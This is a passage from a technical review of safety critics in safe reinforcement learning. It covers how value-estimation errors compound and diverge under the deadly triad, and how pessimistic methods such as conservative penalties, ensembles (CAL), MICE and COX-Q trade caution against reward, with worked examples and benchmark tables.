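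The critic caused only part of the difficulty. On the hardest task, moving eight cubes, the agents struggled to achieve anything unless they also split the job into subgoals. Park and colleagues attribute this to the policy, which has to learn a complicated rule for choosing actions even if the value estimates are perfect.

### Shortening the chain

Longer targets reduce the bound as well as the measured error. If an n-step target is no harder to fit than a one-step target, the bound becomes ε/(1 − γⁿ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it falls from 1.0 at n = 1 to 0.025 at n = 50. The noise and off-policy bias described in the previous section make this figure optimistic.

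Ignoring everything after the training window is much riskier. In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) construct a case where a greedy action earns 1 at every step but brings a large penalty just after the window ends. With eleven greedy actions and a penalty of 100, the total is −89, while a patient agent would get 0. A learner that scores only the window prefers the greedy policy however much data it has. They count n-step targets among the methods that shorten the horizon, but this example doesn't apply to an n-step target that ends with the critic's estimate, because that estimate can still include the later penalty.

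Splitting the path in half also shortens the chain of backups. *Transitive RL* (2025) computes the value of a long path from the values of two shorter ones, each of which can be split again. With even splits, a path of 1,024 steps needs ten levels of backups, compared with about 1,024 for one-step backups. The method often outperformed both TD and Monte Carlo methods on simulated robot tasks of more than 1,000 steps.

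The approach has to choose where to split, and *GTRL* points out that this requires a maximum over possible midpoints. Taking that maximum brings back selection bias. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) uses only midpoints on the recorded path and learns values for short segments before the long ones that depend on them. Its long-range values were substantially more precise than those of Transitive RL. The halving step alone only measures how well the recorded behaviour did, so the method needs a second training objective to find better routes.

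When a critic adds its estimates for the two halves of a path, it also adds their errors, so in the worst case the total error still grows with the number of steps, even with fewer levels. A reachability critic could gain more because it takes the higher of the worst dangers on the two halves, and the error in a maximum is no larger than the larger of the two errors going in. Each level would then add at most ε, so 1,024 steps would give an error of about 0.11 instead of 10.24. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes the critic can score a segment between any two given states.

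### Does a better critic make the agent safer?

If critic errors can grow this large, a badly trained critic should lead to more harm. Brahmanage and Kumar tested this with their method, which gives the agent a cost budget. A cost critic first estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each recorded action. The agent then trains on each action paired only with budgets that cover that estimate. If the estimate is too low, the agent learns to take a high-cost action when it has little budget left.

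The fully trained method stayed within its cost limit on all 38 benchmark tasks. Brahmanage and Kumar then stopped the critic's training early on six of them. The table shows the agent's cost as a multiple of the limit, so a value above 1 is a violation.

| Task | 20% of critic training | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle1 | 2.79 | 1.22 | 1.72 | 0.50 |
| CarCircle2 | 2.49 | 3.36 | 1.03 | 0.53 |
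| CarGoal1 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Hopper | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

They describe the effect as "minor", which is fair for HalfCheetah but not for the two CarCircle tasks, where the cost was about five times as high with the least-trained critic. Three of the six agents exceeded the cost limit at 20% of training. Even the CarGoal agents, which stayed within the limit, had costs about 50% higher.

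Another of their experiments also suggests that the critic matters. They varied the expectile on eight tasks. On seven of them, the setting closest to a pure minimum, which gives the lowest cost estimates, led to higher actual costs than the setting closest to an ordinary average. On Hopper, the cost was 1.19 times the limit near the minimum and 0.21 times the limit near the average. The exception was a rolling-ball task, where the cost was 0.07 times the limit near the minimum and 3.79 times the limit near the average.

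The method also has some protection against a bad critic. While running, the agent calculates its remaining budget from the costs it has actually incurred, so a high-cost mistake makes it more cautious afterwards. A safety filter that relied on the critic alone wouldn't have this correction.

The effect of these errors also depends on how training uses the estimates. Many offline methods imitate the recorded actions but give more weight to those that seem better than average. The weight is exp(A/τ), where A is the action's estimated advantage and τ is a constant. At τ = 0.5, overestimating A by 2 multiplies the weight by about 55, so a few badly judged actions can dominate training. Keswani and colleagues prove that the variance of these updates grows exponentially with the error in A. Their method instead follows the slope of the critic, so the variance grows only linearly with the variance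 of the critic's error. It met the cost limit on every task they tested.

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) found that this kind of weighting can fail even with correct values. They used it with a learned safety value on nine tasks, then replaced the learned value with the true cost of each step or the true discounted future cost. Neither replacement made the agent safer on any task. The table shows five of the nine tasks.

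| Task | Cost limit | Learned value | True cost per step | True future cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 0 | 235 | 297 |
| Ant | 20 | 0 | 169 | 251 |
| CarGoal2 | 25 | 29.4 | 37.7 | 35.7 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 22.1 | 35.0 | 32.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 25 | 50.0 | 83.7 | 73.6 |

Haroon and Fleming suggest that the learned value did better because it spread the danger of rare costly events to nearby states, which warned the agent earlier. But the agent was also safer partly because it did less. On HalfCheetah, it earned a reward of 544 with the learned value, compared with about 2,700 with each of the true values.

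The learned value came from comparing pairs of short clips, not from bootstrapping, so the experiment doesn't measure the harm done by bootstrapping errors. It shows that accurate values aren't enough if training uses them badly. The agents also mostly imitated recorded behaviour, as in Brahmanage and Kumar's study, which limits how much a bad critic can worsen their behaviour. A filter or warning light depends directly on the critic's estimate, so neither study shows that such a system would work with a poor critic.

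Haroon and Fleming explain the failure with a corridor in which the agent must choose between a safe and a risky action at every step. In one version, a fifth of the recorded runs are entirely safe, and in the rest the agent chose at random, taking the safe action 70% of the time. The safe action therefore makes up 76% of the data at each step. Weighting it 20 times as heavily as the risky one produces a policy that picks it 98.4% of the time. At that rate, the chance of avoiding the risky action for 100 steps is about 21%, and for 1,000 steps it is less than one in a million. Raising the chance for 1,000 steps to 90% would take a weight ratio of about 3,000.

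Here the small errors add up in the policy, and they remain even with a perfect critic. Imitating only the runs that were safe from start to finish removes them. When Haroon and Fleming did this using the true labels, the agent stayed within the limit on eight of the nine tasks, including all three Goal tasks in the table. Weighting single steps more sharply also worked on PointGoal1, lowering the cost to 16.4, but it cut the reward by more than a third and never got CarGoal2 or PointGoal2 under the limit.

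## When the estimates diverge: the deadly triad

The bound on compounding error, ε/(1 − γ), assumes that training ends with the critic close to its targets. Sometimes the critic never gets close, because each update moves the target further than it moves the estimate. The estimates then diverge, growing for as long as training continues.

Estimates can diverge when training combines bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) credits the name "deadly triad" to Sutton and Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook. Safety critics often have all three ingredients. For example, *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a simple baseline in which a network learns a policy's costs by one-step backups from a fixed log that a different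 policy produced.

### Two states and one weight

Suppose a robot walks from a hallway into a workshop and incurs no cost in either place. The critic's only input is the number of machines nearby, which is 1 in the hallway and 2 in the workshop. It multiplies this number by a single weight w, so its cost estimates are w and 2w, and both are exactly right when w = 0.

A cautious supervisor stops every run as soon as the robot enters the workshop. The data then contain many steps from the hallway to the workshop but none from the workshop onwards. With a step size of α, the TD update is

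w ← w + α(γ × 2w − w) = w + α(2γ − 1)w

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each update multiplies w by 1.098. At w = 10, the target for the hallway is 19.8. The update raises w to 10.98, which also raises the estimate for the workshop, so the next target is 21.7 and the gap between estimate and target grows from 9.8 to 10.8. After 100 updates, w is about 11,500 times its starting value.

| Updates | Hallway, starting at w = 0.01 | Workshop | Hallway, starting at w = −0.01 | Workshop |
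|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| 50 | 1.07 | 2.14 | −1.07 | −2.14 |
| 100 | 115 | 230 | −115 | −230 |

A smaller α slows the growth but doesn't stop it. The estimates diverge for any γ above 0.5, and a safety critic needs a γ close to 1 to detect distant failures.

If w starts positive, the hallway's estimate passes a limit of 1.5 after 54 updates. A safety filter would then block everything, and someone would probably investigate. If w starts negative, the filter approves everything. A total of costs can't be negative, so an estimate of −115 is wrong, but the filter only checks whether the estimate is under the limit. The penalty weight λ would also fall to zero, so training would ignore cost.

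A simple repair is to replace any negative target with 0. In this example, a negative w then moves 10% closer to 0 with each update, but a positive w still diverges. Reachability critics have a similar protection built in. If the danger signal ℓ is −1 in both places, the undiscounted target for the hallway is max{−1, 2w}. A negative w settles at −1, which is right for the hallway but makes the workshop's estimate −2, too low by 1. A positive w still grows by 10% per update, so in this example a reachability critic can diverge only towards false alarms.

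### Removing one ingredient at a time

Without bootstrapping, the target is the observed cost, which is always 0. Each update multiplies w by 0.9, so almost none of the starting error remains after 100 updates.

Longer targets are a partial version of this. Suppose the robot, left alone, would stay in the workshop and have a 1% chance of finishing its shift at each step. With ten-step targets, w would grow about 560-fold on average over 100 updates, and with targets of 35 steps or more it would shrink. But the supervisor would have to let the runs continue that long.

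Without function approximation, the critic has a separate table entry for each state. If the hallway's entry starts at 0.01 and the workshop's at 0.02, the hallway's rises to 0.0198 and stops there. The estimate is stable but still wrong, because no data ever correct the workshop's entry.

To remove the off-policy data, we let the robot finish its shift, which takes 100 steps in the workshop on average. Most of these steps lower w by 0.4%, and the last lowers it by 40%. Including the step from the hallway, a run of average length multiplies w by about 0.44.

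Training on the two places equally often doesn't stop w from growing, because the robot spends 100 times as long in the workshop. Over 100 rounds with one update for each place, w would typically grow by a factor of about 4,600. Safety researchers often change the proportions in the training data on purpose, for example by replaying rare near-failures more often than they occurred.

### What theory guarantees

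The two-state example is adapted from *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997). The paper proved that TD learning with a linear critic, which is a weighted sum of features, converges if training samples states as often as the policy visits them. If the sampling ignores how the system moves between states, the critic can diverge. A conference version, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, shows that for any sampling distribution other than the policy's own, one-step TD diverges for some process and some linear critic.

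A critic that converges can still be inaccurate. The same theorem bounds the final error at (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) times the smallest error any choice of weights could achieve. At γ = 0.99, that factor is 100 for one-step targets and about 6 for TD(λ) with λ = 0.95. The theorem also weights each state's error by how often the policy visits it, so the estimate for a dangerous state that the policy rarely reaches can be very wrong without adding much to the total.

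Divergence doesn't require off-policy data either. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear critic that diverges even when the data come from the policy itself. They called the example somewhat contrived and left open whether an ordinary neural network could diverge in the same way.

A critic can diverge even when it has enough weights to give every state any value, unlike the two-state critic, which has only one weight. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gives an example. Its usual textbook version has seven states, eight weights, and no rewards or costs. The policy always moves to state 7, but the data cover all seven states equally. TD diverges at any step size, even if each update uses exact averages instead of samples.

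The estimates diverge because all the states share one weight, which counts double in state 7. With the usual starting weights, the estimate is 12 for state 7 and 3 for each of the others. The other six states have a target of 0.99 × 12 = 11.88, so their updates raise the shared weight, and state 7's estimate rises by twice that amount. State 7's target is only 1% below its estimate, so its updates barely lower the weight.

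Several methods avoid this, and *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) lists their drawbacks:

- Baird's residual algorithms learn slowly and need two independent samples of each next state. A simulator can provide these, but a real robot usually can't return to exactly the same state and try again.
- Least-squares TD would give the right answer of 0 in the two-state example, but the work per step grows with the square of the number of weights. For a network with a million weights, the matrix would have a trillion entries.
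- Gradient TD methods need a second set of weights with its own step size, which makes them harder to implement.

The paper keeps the standard method and proves convergence only for systems that look statistically the same when run backwards. A robot that can fall over isn't one of them, because it often goes from stumbling to lying on the floor but never the other way.

### Fifty-seven Atari games

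Van Hasselt and colleagues tested whether the triad causes problems in practice. They trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, running each of 336 combinations of settings three times per game, for about 20 million frames per run. Rewards were between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so all true values had to be between −100 and 100. They called it soft divergence when an estimate went outside this range.

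No run diverged without limit, but soft divergence was common. It affected 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, which uses the same network to choose the next action and to estimate its value. The table shows how often soft divergence occurred as each ingredient of the triad varied.

| What they varied | Plain Q-learning | Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before bootstrapping, from 1 to 10 | 94% → 21% | Also fell |
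| Network size, from small to large | 53% → 67% | About 10% throughout |
| Replay, from uniform to strongly favouring surprising steps | 52% → 77% | 2% → 23% |

They had expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less, but with plain Q-learning the opposite happened. (Even their largest network was small by today's standards, with 512 units in its one fully connected hidden layer.)

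Unlike van Hasselt's original method, the double Q-learning here takes its value estimates from a target network, a delayed copy of the critic like the one in SQRL. It therefore both reduces selection bias and delays the targets. To separate the two effects, van Hasselt and colleagues also tried a version that reduced selection bias but took its values from the current network. It diverged softly in 33% of runs, less often than plain Q-learning but more often than either method that used the delayed copy. So selection bias makes divergence more likely, and in a cost critic the bias would tend to push the estimates downwards.

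Many estimates rose above a million and then came back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this by adding a second adjustable weight to the two-state example, which made the estimates grow and then settle at 0. A temporary rise might not matter for a critic used only after training, but it matters a great deal for one that decides which actions the agent may take during training, as in SQRL.

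Agents with soft divergence usually played worse, but some played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000. Van Hasselt and colleagues' explanation is that the estimates still ranked the actions roughly correctly. A safety critic would also need the values themselves to be accurate.

### What a target network does

In the two-state example, a target network slows the divergence. Suppose training copies the critic into the target network every 100 updates. Between copies, the target stays fixed at 1.98 times the old w, and w has time to reach it. So w nearly doubles between copies and takes about 1,400 updates, instead of 100, to grow by a factor of 11,500. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that the linear example still diverges with a target network. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, likewise concludes that target networks don't resolve the problem.

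A target network can guarantee convergence when combined with other modifications. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) proved this in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* for several linear methods that otherwise diverge. They limited the size of the weights in the target network's updates and added ridge regularisation, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero.

The penalty keeps false alarms from growing without limit by pulling the weights towards zero, but this also makes a safety critic underestimate real danger. In the two-state example, a ridge penalty of strength 1 is just enough to stop the divergence, since it changes the update to w + α(2γ − 1 − 1)w. But in a state with one machine and a true cost of 2, the same penalty would give an estimate of 2/(1 + 1) = 1, even if every target were correct.

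Very large critics may be less likely to diverge if they are trained with a target network. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a target network can stabilise off-policy learning when a linear critic has more weights than it needs to fit the data. That result relies on further assumptions and mainly concerns estimating the value of a fixed policy. It doesn't contradict the Atari results, where larger networks did worse mainly without a target network.

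Recent work still treats divergence as a problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that DQN faces the same danger as the linear examples. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) uses a delayed copy of its critic because a critic that supplies its own targets is prone to diverge. It also normalises the signals inside its networks. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) studies soft actor-critic with many updates per step of experience and finds that growth in the size of the value estimates is not recoverable. This is less reassuring than the Atari runs, where large estimates usually came back down.

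Target networks also have a drawback, because their targets are out of date. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer, 2026) reduces this problem by concentrating training on steps where the estimates of the current network and its delayed copy agree. On a set of ten Atari games, this raised the median peak score by 38%. For a safety critic, however, the two estimates might differ most about a danger that the current network has only just learned to predict, and the method trains less on those steps.

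### Keeping the estimate between 0 and 1

A critic that estimates a failure probability can rule out runaway estimates by design. Ascari and colleagues do this in option shielding, which scores whole stretches of behaviour. Converted from the probability of staying safe to the probability of failure F, their critic's target is

1 − p[1 − (1 − β)F(s′)]

where p is the probability that the current step is safe and β is the probability that the stretch of behaviour ends at s′. If p, β and F(s′) are between 0 and 1, so is the target. A table entry moves part of the way from its old value to the target, so it stays in that range too. Their neural critic uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) that turns any number z into one between 0 and 1.

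The sigmoid limits the size of the error, but the feedback that caused it can remain. Suppose the robot's critic estimates a failure probability of σ(w) in the hallway and σ(2w) in the workshop. This time the workshop leads to certain failure, but the supervisor stops every run at the door, so no failure is recorded. If w starts at −0.1, the estimates are 0.475 and 0.450. The hallway's target is 0.99 × 0.450 = 0.446, so training lowers w, which also lowers the workshop's estimate. Both estimates and the training error drift towards 0.

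If w starts at +0.1, the same data lead to estimates of about 0.99. The starting weight alone determines whether the critic rates the workshop as safe or deadly. An unbounded critic could have produced an impossible number such as −115, which a simple check would catch, but an estimate of 0.01 looks confident and reasonable.

A critic in this condition can also be slow to learn from real failures. With squared error, the update to z is proportional to F(1 − F), which is tiny when F is near 0. Starting from F = 0.001 with a step size of 0.1, it takes about 10,000 updates with a target of 1 to raise the estimate to 0.5. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, the update doesn't have this factor, and the same increase takes about 80 updates.

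Ascari and colleagues use squared error. They also raise the sigmoid to a fixed power, 2 or 4 depending on the map, so that the network can represent very small probabilities of staying safe without extreme values of z. At a safety probability of 0.001, a power of 4 makes the slope about three times as steep, which helps the critic correct a false alarm. At 0.999, the slope is unchanged, so the power doesn't help correct a false-safe. Their optimiser, Adam, partly compensates for small slopes by rescaling the updates, but it can do little for a rare failure if more common states dominate the batch.

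These calculations show a risk that Ascari and colleagues did not observe. They report accurate estimates on both maps, and almost no violations on the larger one when the agent used a pretrained critic. Their setting also makes a stuck critic unlikely. Logical rules, which they assume are correct, provide p at every step, so the critic gets a direct warning next to every hazard. Each episode also ends after a limited number of steps, and the larger map is only 43 by 43 cells. A critic that learns only from rare crashes has none of these advantages.

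### Has a safety critic ever diverged?

There seems to be no published case of a safety critic whose estimates grew without limit. Searches of preprints on safe reinforcement learning found none, though they would miss unpublished failures in companies or laboratories. The concern that a safety critic could diverge is based on the linear examples and on critics trained to estimate reward.

The closest published evidence is about milder problems. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) warns that underestimated costs can lead to unsafe policies in offline training, but this is a bias, which can be large without growing indefinitely. Rao and colleagues varied the constant that multiplies the safety margin from 200 to 2,000. Higher values generally improved the reward and kept the agent safe, but values that were too high made training unstable on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. Their plots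 for this test show reward and cost per episode, not the critics' estimates, so it isn't clear whether either critic diverged.

The lack of published cases is weak evidence that safety critics don't diverge. Researchers tend to fix or abandon a training run when its value estimates diverge, and papers on safe reinforcement learning often report only what the agent did. Many safety critics also use a target network, a sigmoid output or a second critic, all of which can hide or reduce the problem. But safety critics often need a higher γ than game-playing agents, and a filter or supervisor may keep the data from including the very states where the estimates need correcting.

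Soft divergence could also go unnoticed in a cost critic. If each step costs 0 or 1 and γ is 0.99, the discounted total cost can be anywhere from 0 to 100. With a limit of 25, an estimate could swing from far below the limit to far above it and still pass the test van Hasselt and colleagues used.

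## Deliberate pessimism and its costs

None of the repairs so far makes a critic exact. Many researchers therefore raise its estimates so that the remaining errors cause false alarms instead of false-safes.

### A penalty on unfamiliar actions

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, add a penalty to the training of a failure-probability critic. In each state, training minimises the average of

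½(F(s, a) − target)² + α[F averaged over recorded actions − F averaged over the current policy's actions]

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty, which raises the estimates for actions the current policy would take and lowers them for actions in the data. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, an offline method that pushes reward estimates down, but here the penalty has the opposite sign.

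For a critic stored in a table, the minimum is easy to find:

F(s, a) = target + α(π(a)/π_old(a) − 1)

Here π(a) is how often the current policy takes the action, and π_old(a) is the action's share of the data. Suppose the recorded driver braked 80% of the time and swerved 20%, while the current policy does each half the time. With α = 0.1, the estimate for swerving rises by 0.15 and the estimate for braking falls by 0.04. The average estimate over the current policy's choices is 0.06 too high, but braking looks slightly safer than it is. If the data came from the current policy, the penalty would have no effect.

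The critic also works as a filter. The agent draws up to 100 candidate actions and looks for one whose score is below

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate)

where χ is the permitted failure probability. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, ε is 0.0002, far smaller than a network's usual errors. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest score, which brings back selection bias. Among 100 equally dangerous actions with independent noise of 0.1, the lowest score is too low by 0.25 on average.

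On simulated robots that had to navigate, push blocks or walk, the method cut catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier approaches and earned similar or better reward. Lowering χ reduced failures further but slowed the growth of reward. Even at χ = 0, quite a few failures occurred, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to the critic's errors early in training.

They also prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update. One term in it is √(2δ)γε_C/(1 − γ)², where δ limits the size of the update and ε_C is the largest average change in danger that the new policy's actions cause in any state. If γ is 0.99 and δ and ε_C are both 0.01, this term is 14. The bound then falls below 1 only if the critic overestimates danger by at least 0.13 on average.

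### Adding the spread of several critics

CAL (conservative augmented Lagrangian), the method that Wu and colleagues built to counter underestimated costs, trains several cost critics that differ only in their starting weights. It replaces the single estimate with

mean + k × standard deviation

Suppose five critics estimate the cost of an action at 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.9. Their mean is 1.4 and their population standard deviation is 0.303. Adding k standard deviations to the mean gives a pessimistic estimate of 1.55 with k = 0.5 and 2.01 with k = 2. If the limit is 1.5, the mean is within it but both pessimistic estimates are over.

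CAL uses this estimate to train the policy and to adjust the penalty weight λ. It also changes the weight that the policy sees to

max{0, λ + m(pessimistic estimate − d)}

where d is the cost limit and m is a positive constant. If λ = 1 and m = 10, an estimate of 1.55 raises the weight to 1.5 straight away, and an estimate of 1.45 lowers it to 0.5. This keeps the policy close to the limit instead of swinging across it. The agent then gathers more data about the same few policies, so the critics' disagreement shrinks and the extra caution fades.

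In tests on simulated robots with hazards or speed limits, CAL matched the rewards of the best on-policy methods with far less data and fewer violations during training. With k = 0, violations rose significantly, and on two of the tasks the agent never learned to meet the limit. Larger values of k generally lowered cost, but too large a value also limited reward.

Wu and colleagues then tried CAL on a real advertising platform, where a policy bid for 47,244 advertisers and could be updated only once a week. The constraint was each advertiser's target return on investment. In the third and fourth weeks, CAL brought in 3.5 and 2.4 times the payments of the best competing method. Its violation rates were slightly lower than that method's but still 18% and 17%, so a pessimistic critic can outperform other methods and still be far from reliable.

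### Raising the cost near past failures

MICE (memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation), from Gao and colleagues, raises cost estimates only near states that have already caused harm. It stores compressed versions of recent unsafe states and finds the ten closest to the current one. A stored state at distance l contributes 0.001/(l² + 0.001), and the extra cost c_I is the square root of the sum of the ten contributions. Before rescaling, the extra cost is 3.0 if all ten are at a distance of 0.01, 0.95 if they are at 0.1, and 0.1 if they are at 1.

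The critic's target becomes c + w × c_I + γĈ(s′, a′). The weight w rises when the critic's estimate is below the costs measured on the current policy's runs and falls when the estimate is above them. This is a stronger check than disagreement between critics because it uses measured costs. But the memory can't account for a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet. The published rule also multiplies w by γⁿ at the nth update, which helps the critic converge to the true cost but would leave an underestimate late in training almost uncorrected.

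On four simulated running robots, MICE stayed within the cost limit throughout training. On four navigation tasks, it had significantly fewer violations than the comparison methods, with similar or higher reward. Its critic's estimates also moved close to the measured costs.

Gao and colleagues then replaced the remembered cost with a fixed constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three versions earned less reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A likely reason is that a constant raises the estimates for safe and dangerous actions equally, so it doesn't help the policy tell them apart.

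### Dropping the lowest predictions

Each critic in COX-Q (constrained optimistic exploration Q-learning), from Li and colleagues, predicts a set of quantiles, which are evenly spaced points in the distribution of possible costs. Suppose one critic predicts 0, 0, 1, 2 and 5, and another predicts 0, 1, 1, 3 and 6. The ten numbers average 1.9, and dropping the two lowest raises the average to about 2.4.

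The size of this increase depends on randomness in the costs as well as error in the critics. If most runs from a state incur no cost and a few incur a high one, dropping the zeros raises the estimate even when both critics are exact. In the navigation tasks, where costs were rare, Li and colleagues turned off truncation because it could suppress learning, and instead took a cautious estimate from the upper part of the distribution. Costs in these tasks eventually fell below the limit, but the critic still underestimated them early in training.

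When they did use truncation, on simulated robots with a speed limit, test costs soon fell almost to zero. They also trained simulated cars and tested each one on 2,000 trips per scenario. The table compares COX-Q with SAC-Lagrangian, CAL and ORAC. ORAC explores more freely, and in this test it had the same kind of truncated critics as COX-Q.

| | SAC-Lagrangian | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
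| Overtaking: collisions | 194 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Overtaking: timeouts | 2 | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Overtaking: accidents in training | 1,570 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection: collisions | 33 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| Intersection: timeouts | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Intersection: accidents in training | 1,755 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction: collisions | 55 | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| T-junction: timeouts | 0 | 17 | 86 | 5 |
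| T-junction: accidents in training | 1,965 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

The two methods with truncated critics had the fewest collisions, although CAL had fewer accidents than either during training. Each result comes from a single training run. Each collision counted as 10 toward a limit of 0.01, so (ignoring discounting) the limit allowed about one collision in a thousand trips. COX-Q collided on about one trip in twenty when overtaking.

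### Why pessimism should make a critic safe

For an ensemble like CAL's, the argument has four steps:

1. Wherever the critics' mean is too low, they disagree by enough that k standard deviations cover the gap.
2. The pessimistic estimate is therefore never below the true cost.
3. The agent acts only when the pessimistic estimate is within the limit.
4. The true cost is therefore always within the limit.

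Wu and colleagues put the same reasoning in terms of whole policies. If the pessimistic estimate is never below the true cost, every policy that satisfies the constraint under the estimate also satisfies it under the true cost.

The logic is sound, but an agent doesn't always keep the estimate under the limit. When no action passes, the conservative critic's filter lets through the one with the lowest estimate, and a penalty weight only discourages high costs. Counting how often the estimate exceeds the limit at least makes these problems visible.

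It is much harder to check that the critics' disagreement is large enough to cover their error. The formula doesn't guarantee this, whereas the critics in the next section provably err on only one side. The disagreement must also cover the error for the actions the agent ends up choosing, and training steers the agent towards actions with low pessimistic estimates, including any for which all the critics' estimates are too low.

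### When all the critics are wrong together

Take the earlier example, with a cost of 0.2 per step, γ = 0.9 and a true discounted cost of 2. Five critics start with different weights, but all of them train on the same target, which uses an estimate of 1 for the next state. That target is

0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1

Once all five fit it, their mean is 1.1 and their standard deviation is 0, so the pessimistic estimate is 1.1 for any value of k, well under a limit of 1.5.

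Giving each critic its own target removes this link, but the critics still share the same data. If a supervisor stops every run just before the pit, and the log records each stop as a safe ending, all the critics learn to rate the last cell as safe once they have fitted the data, whatever their starting weights. If the log had no data on that cell, the critics' estimates for it would probably differ, and the pessimistic estimate would rise.

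Even without a shared bias, correlated errors weaken the method a lot. Suppose five critics' errors average zero and follow a bell curve. The mean of their estimates plus two standard deviations is below the true cost 0.8% of the time if the errors are independent, but 29% of the time if they have a correlation of 0.9. Using fifty critics instead of five only lowers the 29% to about 26%.

In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) tested how well disagreement among cost critics tracks error. Their method trains five critics on a shared target and discourages actions on which they disagree. One of their theoretical results assumes independent critics, which they call an "analytical idealization" because the critics share data and targets. The critics' predictions had an average correlation of 0.92, but this doesn't prove that their errors were shared, since accurate critics would also agree.

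The more direct test used 223,607 steps from 15 trained policies. The rank correlation between disagreement and the size of the critics' error was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Disagreement also identified the largest tenth of the errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52 (chance is 0.5).

Disagreement among the critics was better at detecting missing data. Hou and colleagues removed the 20% of states with the largest observations from the training data and retrained the critics. Although the critics shared their targets, their disagreement identified such states on new runs with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.59 for critics trained on an equally large random sample.

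They then repeated the removal test with targets computed from complete runs. This time, removing the data also made disagreement a better guide to error, raising the rank correlation by 0.13, compared with 0.003 for the bootstrapped targets. This supports their explanation that a bias in the shared target can stop disagreement from tracking error. The costs in these tests were artificial (a small penalty for movement and a large one when the observations passed a threshold), so the numbers may not hold for real hazards.

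### What the caution costs

A pessimistic estimate rules out some safe policies. If the five critics' mean is correct and their standard deviation is 0.3, a limit of 1.5 is effectively 1.35 with k = 0.5, and 0.9 with k = 2. This pessimism can persist because an agent that avoids an action never collects the data that would bring the critics' estimates for it closer together. CAL's adjustment to the penalty weight reduces this problem near the limit but doesn't make the agent explore policies further from it.

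In a filter, the same caution produces false alarms. An agent that is too cautious may also never finish its task. ORAC's car ran out of time on 887 of 2,000 overtaking trips. COX-Q had the same kind of critics but no timeouts on the same task, so the difference can't be due to the critics alone.

Pessimism can also flatten the estimates that the policy learns from. Suppose a critic with a sigmoid output assigns two actions failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. Adding 5 to the sigmoid's input raises these estimates to 0.94 and 0.99. The gap between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.05, so the policy gets a much weaker signal about which action is safer. If λ is also high, training pushes the policy hard to reduce the estimated cost but gives it little information about how.

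Hou and colleagues found no consistent trade-off between reward and cost when they removed their penalty for disagreement. On a pushing task, the penalty lowered the average cost of the worst episodes from 0.55 to 0.52 but cut the reward from 0.80 to 0.15. It raised both on a button-pressing task, and on a hopping robot it raised the reward and lowered the cost. The results varied so much between training runs that these differences may be due to chance.

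### Against a known answer

The double integrator, one of the two control problems in the racing study by Chen and colleagues, has a known correct answer, so it shows what a conservative critic gets wrong. A particle moves along a line and must stay between −1 and 1, and the agent controls only its acceleration. With a maximum braking rate of 1, the stopping distance at speed v is v²/2. A particle at position 0.5 moving right at a speed of 0.9 can stop at 0.905, so it is safe. At a speed of 1.1, it can't stop before 1.105, so failure is certain.

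Chen and colleagues trained the critics on random actions. The conservative rule consistently had a lower AUROC than SQRL's plain rule, even though they tuned the settings for both.

Raising every score by the same amount wouldn't change the AUROC, so the conservative critic must have given some safe states higher danger scores than some doomed ones.

Bootstrapping can cause this if the penalty raises the estimate at every backup. Suppose each increase is 0.02 and γ = 0.99. On a path that never fails, the increases add up to 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2. One step before a certain crash, the estimate is about 0.99 + 0.02 = 1.01, because the run ends there and there is little time for increases to build up. The safe state now looks twice as dangerous as the doomed one. (This is a calculation for an uncapped critic, and other errors may have contributed in the experiment.)

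A threshold of 1.5 would allow the crash and block the safe path, and a threshold low enough to block the crash would still block the safe path.

### Pessimism where the data are thin

The Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), from Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, tries to avoid these costs by varying the strength of the conservative penalty. It uses one critic and measures how unusual each training example is:

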